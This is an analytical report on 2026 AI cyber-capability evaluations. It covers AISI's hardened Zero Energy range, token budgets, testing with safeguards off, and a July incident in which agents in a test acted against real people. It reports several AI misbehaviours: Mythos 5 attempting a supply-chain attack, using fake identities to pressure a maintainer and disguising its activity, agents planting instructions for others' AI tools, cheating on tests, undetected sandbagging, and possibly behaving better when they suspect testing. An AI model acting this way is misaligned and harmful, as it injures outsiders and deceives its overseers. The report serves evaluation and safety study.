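The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture.

The network has three separate Windows domains: one for the company's offices, one for managing the systems and one for research. An administrator of one domain does not automatically have rights in the others, so an intruder who takes over the office domain still has to find a way into the research domain.

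When AISI calls this network hardened, it means that it has controls such as these:

- single sign-on, which manages staff logins centrally
- a dedicated workstation for administrators, which keeps their powerful accounts off ordinary office computers
- signed or encrypted internal traffic, which an intruder can't easily alter or read
- endpoint protection on each machine

The models started on a computer that had hacking tools and could send traffic to the network, but they had no login for any of the three domains. AISI gave them one objective, to recover the stored password data of the research domain's main administrator account, and told them nothing about how to do it. That data would give them control of the domain's Windows machines. The builders had not deliberately built in a route, so nobody knew whether the range could be solved until the first success.

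### The results

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs solved | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |
| Median tokens | 73.1 million | – | – |
| Fastest run | 5 hours 18 minutes, about $50 | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost two-fifths as much. Its fastest run is a poor guide to its usual speed, since half its runs took 15.4 hours or more.

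AISI was most struck by how the two Astra models worked. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It helps explain why Astra's and Sol's scores differ so sharply, because a model that only tried known techniques in turn would probably do well on networks with common weaknesses and badly on this one.

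Astra's successes also prove that the range had a route to the objective, so Sol failed because of its own limits or its limited budget. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

### How certain is 12 out of 12?

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. A model with a true success rate *p* solves all 12 runs with probability *p*¹². The 95% interval extends down to the rate at which this probability is only 2.5%:

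*p* = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

The result is therefore compatible with a model that fails about one run in four. The lower limit for GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 is about 72%. AISI started a twelfth run of that model, but an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. Leaving that run out is reasonable, though a stuck model runs for longer, which makes a fault more likely to interrupt it. Counting the run as a failure lowers the limit to about 62%.

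These limits apply only to Zero Energy, since all 23 successful runs attacked that one network. AISI has a sample of one for estimating what share of similar networks the models could beat. The same formula with one success in one trial gives a lower limit of 2.5%, and even that limit assumes the network was picked at random from all networks with similar controls. Companies would learn more from one run on each of twelve different networks than from twelve runs on the same network.

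### The setup error

AISI meant the models to start outside the company's network, where they would have to take over an outer machine to reach the systems behind it. But the range's router was misconfigured, which let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network. The model could then reach the protected internal services, and the servers that manage the domains' accounts, without first taking over an outer machine.

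The models still had no domain credentials. AISI treats this starting point as an assumed breach, according to Thesis9.

Because of the error, the test doesn't support the claim that the models broke in from outside. It also doesn't show that they would have failed, because a model that can already reach the internal services has no reason to attack the outer machines. Unlike a European bank test with an access leg-up, this test has no record of an attempt to get in unaided.

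The models deserve some credit for noticing the misconfiguration and using it, because real networks contain mistakes like this too. In one of CISA's exercises, the red team got in through a web shell that the organisation's defenders did not know about. But a range with one accidental opening can't show how often a model would find an opening in a real company's outer defences, and AISI did not design this part of the test to measure that.

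The error does not invalidate most of the attack. With network access but no account, the models gained control of the research domain despite the controls inside the network. This starting point is in one way harder than a typical assumed breach, in which testers often also get an ordinary employee's login. It may be easier in another way, because the models could reach the most important servers directly, while internal barriers may block an intruder who has taken over an outer machine from reaching them. Sol presumably had the same opening and failed every time, so the opening was not enough on its own.

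The chance of gaining initial access is still unknown, and it now accounts for almost all of the uncertainty about an attack from outside. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate from the inside position is between 74% and 100%. If it could gain an equally good position in 10% of attempts, it would complete 7–10% of attacks from outside; at 50%, it would complete 37–50%. More runs from the same starting point would narrow these ranges a little, but they would not show whether the chance of gaining access is closer to 10% or 50%.

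AISI plans to run the next version of the range from outside the network and, separately, from a foothold inside it. Dividing the success rate from outside by the success rate from the foothold gives a rough estimate of the chance that a model gets in, provided that the foothold resembles the ones models gain on their own. Suppose a model solved 6 of 12 runs from outside and 12 of 12 from the foothold. The estimate would be 50%, but 6 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 21% to 79%, so AISI would need more than 12 runs for a precise estimate.

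### The other conditions

Most of the remaining conditions made the range easier than a well-run company's network, but several made it harder.

| Condition | Likely effect on the score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No security team, human or AI | Raises it | The endpoint protection could block an action, but nobody investigated or removed the intruder |
| One Windows protection switched off | Raises it | The protection isolates login secrets from the rest of a machine, which makes them harder to steal |
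| Updates from before September 2026 | Raises it, perhaps only slightly | Flaws that software makers had fixed since then were still open |
| Narrow objective | Raises it | The models did not have to find and copy the research, do damage or keep their access |
| Safeguards disabled | Raises it, compared with public use | The models did not refuse to attack |
| No internet access | Lowers it | The models could not look anything up or download tools |
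| No human guidance | Lowers it | A skilled attacker could steer a model away from dead ends |
| No real users | Mostly lowers it | There was nobody to deceive and nobody who left passwords lying around |
| Small network with no cloud services or old, forgotten systems | Could do either | There were fewer ways in but also less to search |

AISI switched off the Windows protection, called virtualization-based security, because it did not work well on the range's simulated machines. Its absence matters more in this test than in many others, since the models' objective was itself a login secret and an attacker usually steals other people's logins on the way to such an objective. However, the published results don't show whether any successful run depended on the missing protection or the missing updates. Updates would hinder a model that relies on published flaws more than one that discovers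 flaws for itself.

The missing security team probably matters most, because the typical run was long. If a security team had a 5% chance each hour of finding the intruder and removing it for good, a run as short as the fastest one, 5.3 hours, would escape removal about 76% of the time. That falls to 45% at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours and 11% at GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours. The two models scored practically the same on the undefended range but would score very differently on a defended one. The 5% is invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure for these models.

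Zero Energy's network has no cloud services, which makes the result hard to apply to a typical company. AISI notes that most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins and security, and that fully on-premises networks are now unusual. Attacking a cloud login service could be easier or harder than attacking Zero Energy's domains, and this test doesn't show which.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than they did here. This is true of the models' ability under these conditions, since a better setup or a larger budget could only help. But the results are not a floor for success against real companies, because the success rate could be well below the one AISI measured if a company had an alert security team and no mistake in its router.

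### Does the result meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity in either of two ways. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model was Critical. It then rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in the system card it published on 17 November, four days after AISI finished testing a pre-release version. AISI says its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

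The first way is to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them without human intervention. Zero Energy is a poor test of this because, although the models worked without human intervention, they attacked one simulated company rather than many real systems. Irregular's tests on real products are closer to this definition. In those tests, GPT-6 Astra found serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

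AISI has the second way in mind. A model qualifies if, given only a high-level goal, it "can devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". Each part of this definition needs separate evidence.

The definition requires **a high-level goal**, and the test came close to this by giving the models an objective without telling them how to achieve it. But the objective named the account whose password data the models had to recover. A truly high-level goal might be "steal the company's research", which would leave the model to work out which systems matter. The difference is small, because any competent attacker knows that a domain's administrator accounts are valuable.

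The **novel strategies** part of OpenAI's definition is the best supported. The builders had not planted a weakness for the models to find, and AISI observed the models doing what it calls original research. The definition does not specify how new a strategy has to be, so an attack that combines known techniques in a new way would satisfy a loose reading but perhaps not a strict one.

**Hardened targets.** The network had the controls listed above, and they stopped Sol. But one important protection was off, the updates were at least two months old and nobody was responding to alerts. If a hardened target must include a working security team, AISI has not tested one. The definition also uses the plural "targets", and AISI tested only one network.

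**"End to end"** is the part of the claim with the weakest support, because the setup error removed the first stage of the attack. The last stage is also missing, since the runs ended once the models had the administrator's password data, before they used it. The models carried out only the middle of an attack, which is long and difficult.

The result makes it considerably more likely that the second definition is met but does not prove it. That may be enough for a safety threshold. If OpenAI wrongly rates a model as High, it may release a dangerous model with weak protections, which is much worse than imposing unnecessary restrictions on some legitimate users by wrongly rating a model as Critical. OpenAI should therefore not wait for a test that covers every part of its definition. But a journalist or minister needs stronger evidence to cite the rating as a fact about what the model can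 do to a real company.

### Five hours against five months

Much of the press coverage reported the time of the fastest run. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and Constantin both put it in their headlines. Constantin's article also gives the median time and cost, but a reader who sees only the headline will overestimate the model's typical speed by a factor of about three.

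Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the time AISI took to build the range. One example is Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026), which means "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it". The name "ChatGPT" is also misleading, because ChatGPT is the product the public uses, with safeguards on, while AISI tested a pre-release model with safeguards off. "British security" sounds like the defences of a real British institution, but the model attacked a simulation.

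Thesis9 objects that the contrast compares building the test with passing it, instead of comparing human attackers with AI ones. AISI's five months included inventing a company and setting up its computers, which no attacker has to do. To learn whether the model is faster than people, AISI would have to time skilled human testers on the same range, from the same starting position.

The five months do matter, because if a harder range takes that long to build and models solve it the first time they try, evaluators will struggle to keep a test that can distinguish between strong models. For this reason, Kovacs (2026) chose the more informative headline, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI has raised its forecasts repeatedly this year and sees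 no sign that progress is slowing.

AISI can still use Zero Energy to compare models by time and cost, as it did with the two Astra models, and it plans to test models from other companies on the range. It can also make the range harder by repairing the router and adding defenders. These changes should take much less than another five months.

The summary of CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions the original security research but not the five hours. The research is better evidence of a change in ability than the speed of one run, because models had already been fast on easier ranges but had not done such research.

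### The government's response

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, says in its subheading that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the centre advises IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

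Exposing fewer systems makes initial access harder. Because of the setup error, Zero Energy provides no evidence of how well this works against these models, but it does make limiting exposure more important. If a model that gets inside usually takes over the research domain despite separate domains and encrypted traffic, a company has to rely more on keeping models out and quickly catching any that get in. The test did not include a security team, so its result is no reason to think that detection and response have stopped working.

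Fast updates help against flaws that are already public, but not against a flaw that a model has just discovered and nobody has reported. The advice to update quickly therefore fits ordinary attacks better than the most impressive part of this result.

The attacks the NCSC was seeing in practice were also ordinary. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the centre had reported a week earlier that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It added that these attacks exploited only familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. AI was making the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

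The two statements are compatible because they concern different models and different targets. The attackers in the earlier report used hacking software with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. AISI tested one of the strongest models in the world without its safeguards. Attackers who can choose their victims also have little reason to do original research while many companies still haven't fixed old flaws.

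The NCSC's warning to "all organisations" is therefore reasonable as advice about what to prepare for, but Zero Energy is not evidence that such attacks are already happening. A company months behind on its updates is in more danger from the attacks the centre described in November than from anything the Astra models came up with in the test.

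## How do the model's budget, tools and safeguards change the result?

Two evaluators can start the same model from the same position on the same network and still get different scores, because they also decide how much text it may process, what software it works through and whether its safeguards are on. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the limit on text from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, its estimate of the longest hacking task the strongest models could reliably complete rose from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. A test without safeguards measures what the model can do, which may be far more than a member of the public could get from the released version.

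### Tokens, tools and prompts

A language model only reads and writes text, so it needs a scaffold to attack anything. The scaffold is a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the output. Each round of commands and output uses tokens, largely because the model rereads everything that has happened so far. If that history is 100,000 tokens long, a budget of 50 million tokens allows about 500 rounds.

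Models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long attack eventually produces more history than they can read. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, had the model summarise the older parts once the history passed 130,000 tokens. Without a method like this, a model would run out of room long before it used up a large budget. But a summary can leave out something important, such as a password the model found hours earlier.

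Elicitation is evaluators' term for the work of getting a model's best performance. It includes writing better instructions and building better scaffolds, and it can have a large effect. The team of agents built by Zhu and colleagues did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agents. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, so they consider their results a conservative estimate of what models can do.

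Results also depend on whether the model gets feedback. In AISI's cyber tests, the scaffold reports whether the model has completed the task, and the model can try again if it hasn't. McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of such feedback in other fields. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated attempts raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and by 9 without it. Such feedback is fairly realistic in hacking, since attackers can usually tell whether they have got into a system.

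A person can also steer the model away from dead ends. OpenAI reports that in assessments led by human experts, GPT-6 Astra broke through a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. When Irregular gave the model only a goal, the model never succeeded against a fully hardened target. The experts' guidance may explain the difference, but so may the choice of targets, and OpenAI does not say how much the experts helped.

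### What a larger budget buys

Until late 2025, tight budgets had little effect on results, because models tended to get stuck early and extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes a study with Irregular that found this was no longer true. Each organisation ran older and newer models on some of its private hacking tasks, with unusually large budgets of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 rounds at Irregular. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that the company designs its tasks to avoid overlap with public ones, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering a solution.

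Both older and newer models did better with more tokens, but the newer ones gained more and could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have made those tasks look too hard for the models.

AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points:

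success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(tokens)

Here *b* is the gain from one doubling, and *a* sets the starting level. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

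The cost of larger budgets is a bigger obstacle for evaluators than for criminals. At the 50-million limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks, the number in McFadyen and colleagues' suite, would cost about $3,550. With 25 times the budget, the total could approach $90,000. A criminal with one target pays for only a few runs, so he may well allow a bigger budget for each than the evaluators did.

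More tokens don't help on every benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual budget on a software engineering benchmark and gained only 0.3 percentage points. On a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an attack to see if it succeeds.

Even in hacking, a medium budget can be better value than the largest one. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a $1 run succeeds 1% of the time, a $10 run 25% of the time and a $60 run 30% of the time. A success then costs $100, $40 or $200 on average. Very short runs waste money because they almost never succeed, and very long ones because many continue after the model has made a mistake it can't recover from. METR (2026), a non-profit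 that measures AI abilities, similarly argues that a raw score is fine if extra spending hardly changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to take spending into account.

### How the budget changes the apparent rate of progress

AISI tracks progress with an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months.

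Both estimates came from tests with a deliberately low budget and a simple scaffold. AISI kept the 2.5-million-token limit so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledged that this understated what the models could do. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, shows that the limit also made progress look slower. For models released over the previous year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At a 60% steeper rate, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would double about every 2.9 months, and would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

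The low limit holds back newer models more because they can attempt longer tasks, which usually take more tokens. In AISI's data, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when AISI raised the limit. The link between task length and token use is only approximate, though. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, within 2.5 million tokens.

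The direction of this effect is better established than its size. When AISI described the suite in May 2026, its longest task was 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon probably exceeds anything AISI measured. AISI had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

Which growth rate to use depends on the purpose. A small-budget test is more relevant to what an amateur with little money could do, while a government planning for attacks by another state should pay more attention to the large budgets.

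### Why evaluators treat a pass as a floor

AISI called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", and evaluators interpret other passes the same way. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do so under the test's conditions, even if it later fails.

A model that fails under a budget limit may simply have run out of tokens, so the failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks every time but was less reliable on the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth every time too. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so in a test capped at 10 million, every model would have appeared unable to complete it.

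Chance can also hide an ability. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 31% (the upper end of a 95% interval). A model could also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do this in an evaluation, the model could do it without its monitors noticing. Reading Astra's written reasoning is therefore not enough to rule out that it underperforms without being told to, though the test is no evidence that it does.

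Evaluators can learn more from a failure by checking whether the model was still making progress when the budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues report that on The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before the 100-million-token limit, so more tokens alone would probably not have helped it. Three of the other four models were still improving at the limit, as were all ten models on the 71 shorter tasks. A model that has stopped improving might still get further with a better scaffold, but its failure is much stronger evidence of a limit in its ability than a failure that occurs while its score is still rising.

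One success in ten attempts proves that a model can do the task, but not that it can do so reliably. The model may also have passed by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer through a flaw in the test, its pass is weak evidence that it could have carried out the attack. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model succeeded before they treat the result as a minimum estimate of its ability.

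### Success in one run or in any of several

Evaluators often run a model several times on each task. They can then report its average success rate or its pass@*k*, the share of tasks it solved at least once in *k* attempts. These two measures can differ widely. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, pass rates of this kind are the main statistics AISI reports in its tests of models before release.

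| Model and test | Success in a single run | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, CyScenarioBench | 59% on average | 9 of 10 scenarios |
| GPT-6 Astra, Atomic Challenges (evasion) | 52% on average | All but 2 tasks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs | Yes |

The last two rows have the same result in the final column, although one model failed most of the time and the other never failed.

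A model's average success rate and the number of tasks it solved at least once can show more together than either does alone. Astra's 59% average on CyScenarioBench includes one scenario it never solved, so it averaged about 66% on the other nine. On the Atomic Challenges, Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 tasks at least once. The two it never solved must have tested evasion, because it had a perfect score in the other two skills.

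The more useful measure depends on whether a real attacker could try again. Someone looking for a flaw in a downloaded program can run the model a hundred times on his own computer without anyone noticing the failures, so one success is enough. An attacker on a company's live network may not get a second try, so the single-run rate is a better guide.

Repeated attempts also use money that could pay for one longer attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same total budget, though not on hacking tasks. On TerminalBench, a set of practical tasks on a computer's command line, models solved 65.7% of tasks with one long attempt and 72.0% with ten shorter ones. The newest models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than with one long attempt. If hacking is similar, a test that gives a strong model many short attempts may understate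 what it could do in one long attack.

### What a test without safeguards measures

Companies protect their released models by training them to refuse harmful requests, running filters that look for misuse, and investigating suspicious accounts. Evaluators who want to measure ability switch such protections off, because otherwise a refusal would count as a failure even if the model had the skill. The company also needs to know how dangerous the model would be without safeguards to decide how strong they should be.

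A test run without safeguards shows what someone could do with an unprotected model, such as a thief who has stolen a copy, rather than what an ordinary customer could do. Some results come from versions in between. OpenAI says its published hacking results for GPT-6 Astra reflect the version available through Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives defenders access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities, rather than the default version.

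| Version tested | Whom the score describes |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Somebody with an unprotected copy of the model |
| Special access, such as Daybreak Blue | Approved security workers |
| Public version | An ordinary customer, or a criminal posing as one |
| Open-weight model | Anyone who downloads it |

Deployed safeguards vary in strength, and AISI has found weaknesses in those of every system it has tested. Outside evaluators can't always check the version the public will use. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI couldn't verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

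A refusal rate also doesn't measure how likely the whole product is to stop an attack. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra says that its jailbreak tests leave out the filters and other protections around the released model. Models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models generated the test prompts, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to score lower. Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, but this gap may exaggerate the improvement.

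A long attack gives safeguards many chances to intervene. If a filter stopped 5% of harmful requests, an attack that needed 60 of them would run uninterrupted only about 5% of the time, while somebody who wanted help with a single step would get it 95% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since attackers can retry or rephrase a request, and a company can ban them for it. But they show why a safeguard might prevent most complete attacks while still letting attackers get a lot of useful help.

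Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so the difference between what the model can do and what the public can do with it largely disappears. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. In July 2026 AISI reported that the best open models performed about as well on its cyber tests as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. If that gap held for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps of 2026. Still, testing a closed model with its safeguards off gives some idea of what the public may be able to do later, though it is weak evidence of what they can do today.

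Open models can also be very cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full-length run on one of its ranges cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models, and it got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but that would help only if the model sometimes got past the point where it usually stops.

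### What criminals can do that tested models cannot

Criminals can deceive employees, buy stolen passwords, look things up online and take as long as they like. Models attacking a simulated network usually can't do most of these things. How much each restriction lowers their scores, if at all, depends on where the test starts.

Attackers deceive employees and buy passwords mainly to get into a network. A test that starts from a foothold already gives the model that access, so there is no need to raise its score further to account for these methods. They can still help inside the network, for example if an attacker buys an administrator's password, but they matter most in tests that start outside.

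A test that allows only attacks on software could greatly understate the risk. Suppose a model could get into 10% of companies through flaws in their software. A criminal who used it might also get into 15% by deceiving an employee and 10% with a stolen password. If the three methods succeeded independently, he could get into 1 − (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90) = 31% of companies by at least one of them. The test would miss about two-thirds of the companies he could get into.

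Blocking internet access can lower a model's score from any starting position. It probably hurts a model that relies on known techniques more than one that can build its own tools, as the Astra models did on Zero Energy. Evaluators have a good reason to block access, because an agent on the internet can reach people who never agreed to take part in the test.

A time limit lowers the score only if it stops a run that would otherwise have succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, so more time could not have raised its success rate, though it might have raised Sol's. Real attackers can also use extra time to wait for users to act. mnemonic's bank testers had no time to wait for an administrator to log in, but a criminal could have waited weeks. On a simulated range with no real users, waiting longer would achieve nothing unless the builders had simulated such a login.

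## What happens when an AI agent breaks the rules of the test?

An agent that breaks the rules of a test can harm people who never agreed to take part. It can also get a score that doesn't measure what its evaluators meant to test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced both problems in July 2026. It reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat in its hacking tests, and a week later it discovered that agents in one of those tests had been acting against real people and organisations.

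### What holds a tester to the rules

A human tester's contract lists the systems the tester may attack and the methods that are off limits. The law backs this up. In Britain, for example, breaking into a computer without permission is a crime, and the client can give permission only for its own systems. A firm that attacked the wrong company would also struggle to find another client, and EU banks need five references before they can hire outside testers. Human testers also understand limits that the contract leaves out, such as not harassing a stranger who maintains software the client uses.

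An AI agent can't be prosecuted or lose a career, so those consequences fall on the people who run it. Training, instructions and technical limits restrain the agent itself. One such limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which systems the agent can reach. A correctly configured sandbox blocks connections to off-limits systems even if the model doesn't act on its training or instructions.

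### The July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that compared an existing cyber range with a new one. Seven models made 122 attempts in total to solve the ranges. AISI switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI did not explicitly tell the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

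Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software the target may use instead of attacking the target directly. It tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

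Agents also sent messages and files to real people and tried to plant instructions for other people's AI tools. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covers disclosures that AISI and a second testing organisation both made on 4 August, and reports that some of the attempts to hack other people's systems succeeded.

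AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The agents had been acting outside the test for up to three days before the alert, which came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring of the test itself.

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions (21%), compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the other models' 44. These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because later agents used what earlier ones had left. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

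AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Other agents have reached real systems because of a configuration error. Anthropic identified four incidents in hacking tests built by one outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had been connected to the open internet by mistake. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* adds that no prompt stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 runs and missed one of the four incidents. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

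If a model is told it has no internet access, it has some reason to think a website it reaches is simulated. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so it investigated whether Mythos 5 had any good reason to think the maintainer was simulated.

### Would a clear prohibition have stopped it?

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point in the July run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. The model was working from a summary of what it had done so far. The AISI researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence to this summary, all suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would do harm.

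Asking a model about the rules is a poor way to find out whether it will follow them. With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When carrying out the task, however, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Five of the other six models compared also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm.

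Mythos 5 attacked much less often, in 3 of 25 samples, when the researchers also added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack. This suggests that AISI's failure to set out rules for internet use mattered. But 12% is still a high rate of violations for a rule that protects strangers, and with so few samples the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Evaluators would normally put the prohibition in the prompt, where it might work better.

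Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason. Every invalid reason they observed supported the conclusion that let the model carry on, and less capable Anthropic models gave such reasons less often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore think that Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete its task, and was not simply bad at weighing evidence. Their evidence that this tendency was the cause is indirect, since they don't know the details of how Anthropic trained the model.

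Anthropic analysed the incident separately. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company called its model's behaviour severe.

### How often other models attack outsiders

On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues report results for eight models across 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario has a hacking task with a stated target and begins after several attempts at the task have failed. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not try.

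| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
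| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring, since a model that holds back because one attack looks difficult may go ahead when another looks easy.

Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Only 11% of runs lacked such a statement, so at least 21 of the 32 percentage points must come from runs in which Astra recognised the simulation at some point. It might behave differently on the real internet, though its attacks still broke the instructions it had been given.

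The low rates for newer Anthropic models, by contrast, may be misleadingly low. These models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their behaviour was being tested, and a model that suspects this may behave better than it otherwise would. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement from Mythos 5 to Opus 5.5 is real.

### Cheating inside the test

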